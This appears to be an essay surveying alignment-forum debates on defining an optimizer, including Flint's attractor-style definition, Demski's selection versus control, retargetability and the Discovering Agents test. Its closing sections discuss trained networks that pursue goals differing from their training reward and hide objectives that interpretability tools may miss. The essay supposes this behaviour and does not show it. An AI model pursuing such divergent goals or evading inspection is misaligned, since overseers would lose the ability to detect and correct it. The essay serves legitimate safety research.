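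A critical review of *The ground of optimization* argued that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance within the basin only gives the system another starting point. The remaining definition describes an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of changing systems. The reviewer thought the definition's main omission was learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a requirement for learning, the reviewer wrote, pandemics and runaway global warming belong to the same class as dangerous AI, although they need very different solutions.

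The post about toasters proposed a definition based on something like retargetability. Roughly, a thing is an optimizer if, for each of a wide variety of other objectives, someone could describe a fairly concrete change that would make it pursue that objective. The description must be much shorter than instructions for building something with that objective from scratch. Toasters don't qualify because no briefly described change would turn one into a machine for making paperclips. Evolving systems do, according to the post, because someone could change what reproduces successfully.

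A simple change can plainly retarget the five-bit program. This is less clear for the forest, where felling the dark trees is a simple change but favours only green beetles. Getting beetles with striped legs might require a breeder to remove the others, and the system boundary would then include the breeder and her target. The post also gives a counterexample to its own definition, a huge collection of special-purpose methods with a switch for choosing among them. A short instruction can retarget this collection, though it may not optimize in any interesting sense. The post still counts it as an optimizer, since anything with such wide abilities could be dangerous.

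### Selection and control

Abram Demski published *Selection vs Control* in June 2019 in response to the 2019 paper. He starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that we can measure optimization by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. For example, the string 11111 is one of 32 possible five-bit strings. Demski argues that this idea combines selection and control, which we should keep separate.

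In selection, a process tries an option, gets feedback on its quality and tries another, as the timetable program does. In control, a process follows a single path and has to steer as it goes, as a heat-seeking missile does on its only flight. We can list the strings that the program might have chosen and compare its answer with a random one, but to say how well the missile did, we have to decide what would otherwise have happened.

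Demski thinks the 2019 definition covers selection and excludes control. It therefore leaves out plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent target represented anywhere. A missile might represent its objective and keep a model of where its target is, but if it calculates its course with a formula, it runs no search and doesn't count as an optimizer. Natural selection arguably does search, but it has no represented objective, so it doesn't count either. A chess program is both a controller and a selector, because every move in a real game counts and it chooses each move by searching through possible ones.

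Demski calls natural selection "obviously a selection process". A reader disagreed and checked it against four features from Demski's post. The table lists the reader's answers next to those for the five-bit program.

| Feature of selection | Natural selection, according to the reader | Five-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| It can try any option directly | No, it only modifies what already exists | Only when it generates the first strings |
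| It gets direct feedback on each option | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier choices don't affect an option's quality | No, earlier organisms make up much of the environment | Yes |
| Only the final output matters | Apparently not, since the current output matters | Yes, for most users |

The reader admitted that Demski had already dealt with the point about trying any option. Demski treats a search that makes small changes as one that considers a shorter list, since the other options are still there. The answers about earlier choices and final outputs are more serious. But the feature about earlier choices doesn't distinguish programs from nature, because the rock-paper-scissors program also lacks it, even though it scores every word in its population.

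Demski considered a sharper definition, in which selection is optimization where only the end result counts and control is optimization where every step counts. He rejected it partly because natural selection seems to him to be selection even though every step counts. He also considered a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The machines never change, so earlier choices don't affect how good a later one is, yet Demski counts this as control because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every trial. By that standard, the forest looks like control, because each trial of a green beetle is a beetle's actual life, whereas trying a bad timetable only uses some of the school's processor time.

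Another reader, who works with control systems, argued that people search only when they can't work out the right action directly. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, no pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm. Demski replied that search also works well when everything is known, as in chess. The hot tub example still shows that a process can reach its target without trying alternatives, so a definition that requires search excludes some processes that steer very effectively.

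By the end of the post, Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process. One of the 2019 paper's authors agreed in the comments and said the paper had concentrated on selection because, on unfamiliar inputs, a system that searches should still choose options that score well on its objective, while a controller may stop working. The author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument. The author wanted a distinction based purely on behaviour, because behaviour causes the damage, but wrote that the paper's authors "haven't been able to come up with one".

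### An exchange about redrawing the boundary

A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* suggested that internal search is a special case of Flint's optimizing systems, because a search that settles on an answer moves the computer's memory from many possible states towards a few. The reader who gave the earlier example of a search that relies on a wrong model objected that this holds only if we redraw the system boundary. The reviewer agreed that it depends on whether the target includes anything outside the computer.

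The other reader then described a case that redrawing the boundary doesn't obviously fix. A program can minimize (w − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(w − 3), to zero and solving for w = 3, without making a series of improving guesses. The reviewer replied that the starting point is the initial contents of the computer's memory, but the other reader doubted that the target would be a subset of such starting states, as Flint's definition seems to require.

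The reviewer's answer is partly right. Whatever number the memory cell for w starts with, it ends with 3, so many starting states do lead to one result. But if someone overwrites the 3 after the program has written it, nothing restores it, whereas a program still running gradient descent would correct the change. On Flint's definition, the direct method would therefore be a weaker optimizing system than gradient descent, although it is the better way to solve the problem.

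### Solving a problem and changing the surroundings

Joar Skalse, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, noted that people call a system an optimizer either because it solves an optimization problem or because it pushes its environment in a particular direction. A program that maximizes a linear function under constraints is an optimizer in the first sense, but if someone connected it to a simulated world, its outputs would not push that world in any particular direction unless the connection was an unusual one. A simple reinforcement learning program can learn to steer such a world, and in Skalse's view it can do so without running an optimization algorithm internally. He thought that some arguments about AI, including one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, go from solving problems to steering the world without explanation.

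The five-bit program solves a problem but steers nothing outside its computer. Natural selection has no stated problem to solve, and whether it steers its environment depends heavily on the boundary. If the boundary is narrow and the system is just the beetles, most of the change happens to them and not to the forest. If the system is the birds and bark instead, the beetles are the environment, and the system pushes them towards brown. If a wide boundary includes the beetles, birds and bark, nothing relevant is left outside to steer.

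Every running program rearranges the matter in its computer, which is the hardest problem for Skalse's distinction. One reader concluded that any system that solves problems also optimizes its environment, at least slightly. Skalse answered that a program that solves linear problems still differs from one that tries to bring its computer into a certain state, even if the first is more powerful. This is convincing for ordinary software, since incidental changes such as heat aren't what the program systematically brings about. But another reader asked what "environment" means outside reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a programmer defines the environment, but a forest has no programmer to define one.

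### Parts that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as the parts of a system that would adapt if the effects of their actions changed. Suppose we treat the beetles' colours as actions, and the birds become better at spotting brown than green. No beetle changes colour, but the population becomes greener over the generations. Similarly, if a programmer makes the five-bit program reward 0s, each string stays as it is while the population moves towards 00000. In both cases, only the population adapts. The definition therefore treats natural selection and the genetic algorithm alike, without requiring a represented objective in either.

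We still have to choose a system boundary when we decide what has to adapt. Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A simple thermostat will keep switching it on, and the room will keep getting colder. The thermostat alone doesn't adapt, but a system that includes its engineer does, because she would design the thermostat differently. Similarly, a trained network with fixed weights may behave as before under new conditions, even though training under those conditions would have produced different weights. If we draw the boundary widely enough, the test could therefore lead us to attribute an engineer's abilities to her thermostat, or a training process's abilities to the network it produced.

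### Objectives that someone can read off

Fowler's correspondent suggested a smaller change to the 2019 definition, a relaxed clause that requires only that someone can deduce the objective fairly easily from how the process works, without running the whole process. This excludes the function R, since nobody can write down R for a system without first knowing what the system does. It admits the five-bit program and the version that never counts, because both contain a test for "1". It also admits hand-derived gradient descent, since anyone can see that 2(w − 3) is zero at w = 3.

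Whether natural selection's objective can be deduced without watching evolution happen depends on how specific the objective has to be. Anyone who understands variation and inheritance can deduce that types that leave more offspring will tend to spread, but this applies to every evolving population. Biologists can sometimes work out a more specific objective, such as brown colouring, from what birds see against bark, but more often they have to experiment or watch what spreads. Even in Tierra, where Ray wrote all the rules, it would have been hard to deduce from them that programs would evolve to capture their parasites' processor time.

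The relaxed clause also needs a boundary, since someone has to decide which mechanism to inspect. An inspector couldn't tell from the beetles' genes alone that brown is an advantage, and would have to look at the forest as well.

The most damaging counterexample to the clause requiring easy deduction is the case the 2019 paper was about, a large neural network that might search through plans and score them by an objective in its weights that no researcher can find. The original definition would count this network as an optimizer, but the clause might exclude it. The clause could refer instead to what an ideal inspector could deduce, but such an inspector might also deduce the course of evolution in a forest. The standard for "easy" would have to depend on something other than researchers' present skills, and the correspondent didn't say what.

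### Does the classification matter?

Fowler's correspondent knew of no argument from evolution to AI that depends on explicit representation, and he had little patience with the question. He pointed out that evolution produced his toenails and machine learning didn't, which is a real difference but irrelevant to any such argument.

Fowler agreed that his three differences could not be used against the sharp left turn, and he edited his post to clarify that his concern was the definition. He wanted a sound framework for thinking about advanced AI, and he took the poor fit with evolution as a sign that this framework needs more care. His concession about AlphaZero did not change that view.

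The correspondent seems right about the main argument from evolution. The argument requires a process that selected for reproductive success and produced brains that pursue other things, whether or not anything in the process represented reproductive success. The 2019 paper has a problem only because of how its glossary defines a base optimizer. The argument still requires some account of what evolution selected for, however, and measures of fitness don't always agree.

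Some of the paper's authors would give up more than the representation clause. Mikulik, in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, says he is happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. For him, the paper's primary claim is that, whatever the right description of agents turns out to be, their own goals will in general differ from the reward used in training. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah distinguished three levels of worry:

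- A trained system might behave badly in new situations in any way at all.
- It might behave badly in a way that makes it sensible to describe the system as pursuing a different goal.
- It might contain an explicit search, an explicit model of the world and an explicit objective.

Shah thought most readers of the paper came away worried about explicit search. He wanted them to worry about systems with a different goal, regardless of how those systems work inside. Evolution is a good example of this because human goals clearly differ from reproductive success, even though nobody knows exactly how brains store those goals.

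The definition matters more to someone who has to examine a trained model. Matthew Barnett, replying to Mikulik, imagined researchers using interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal workings, to find the objective a network maximizes. If the network has no explicit objective, they will have great difficulty finding one and might wrongly conclude that the network is harmless. A definition that ignored whether a network represents an objective would therefore leave out something these researchers need to know.

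Filan's ideal definition would also let people decide whether a controller is an optimizer by inspecting it, without running it. In a later review of his post on bottle caps, he still held that agency is a fact about a system's mechanism. He wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition, and that his post had not started a fruitful public conversation. Flint's definition doesn't meet this standard because it depends on where a system goes from many starting points, and finding that out usually takes some running or simulation.

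*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) and *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) continue work on the problem, and both link to Flint's essay. In a LessWrong discussion of language models, one participant said the definition of an optimizer was still an open research question. As a rough guide, the participant suggested that a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting conditions and past different obstacles. By that guide, AlphaGo is a good example because it always plays to win at Go. A language model that has only learned to continue text is a poor one because a different prompt can lead to a completely different outcome.
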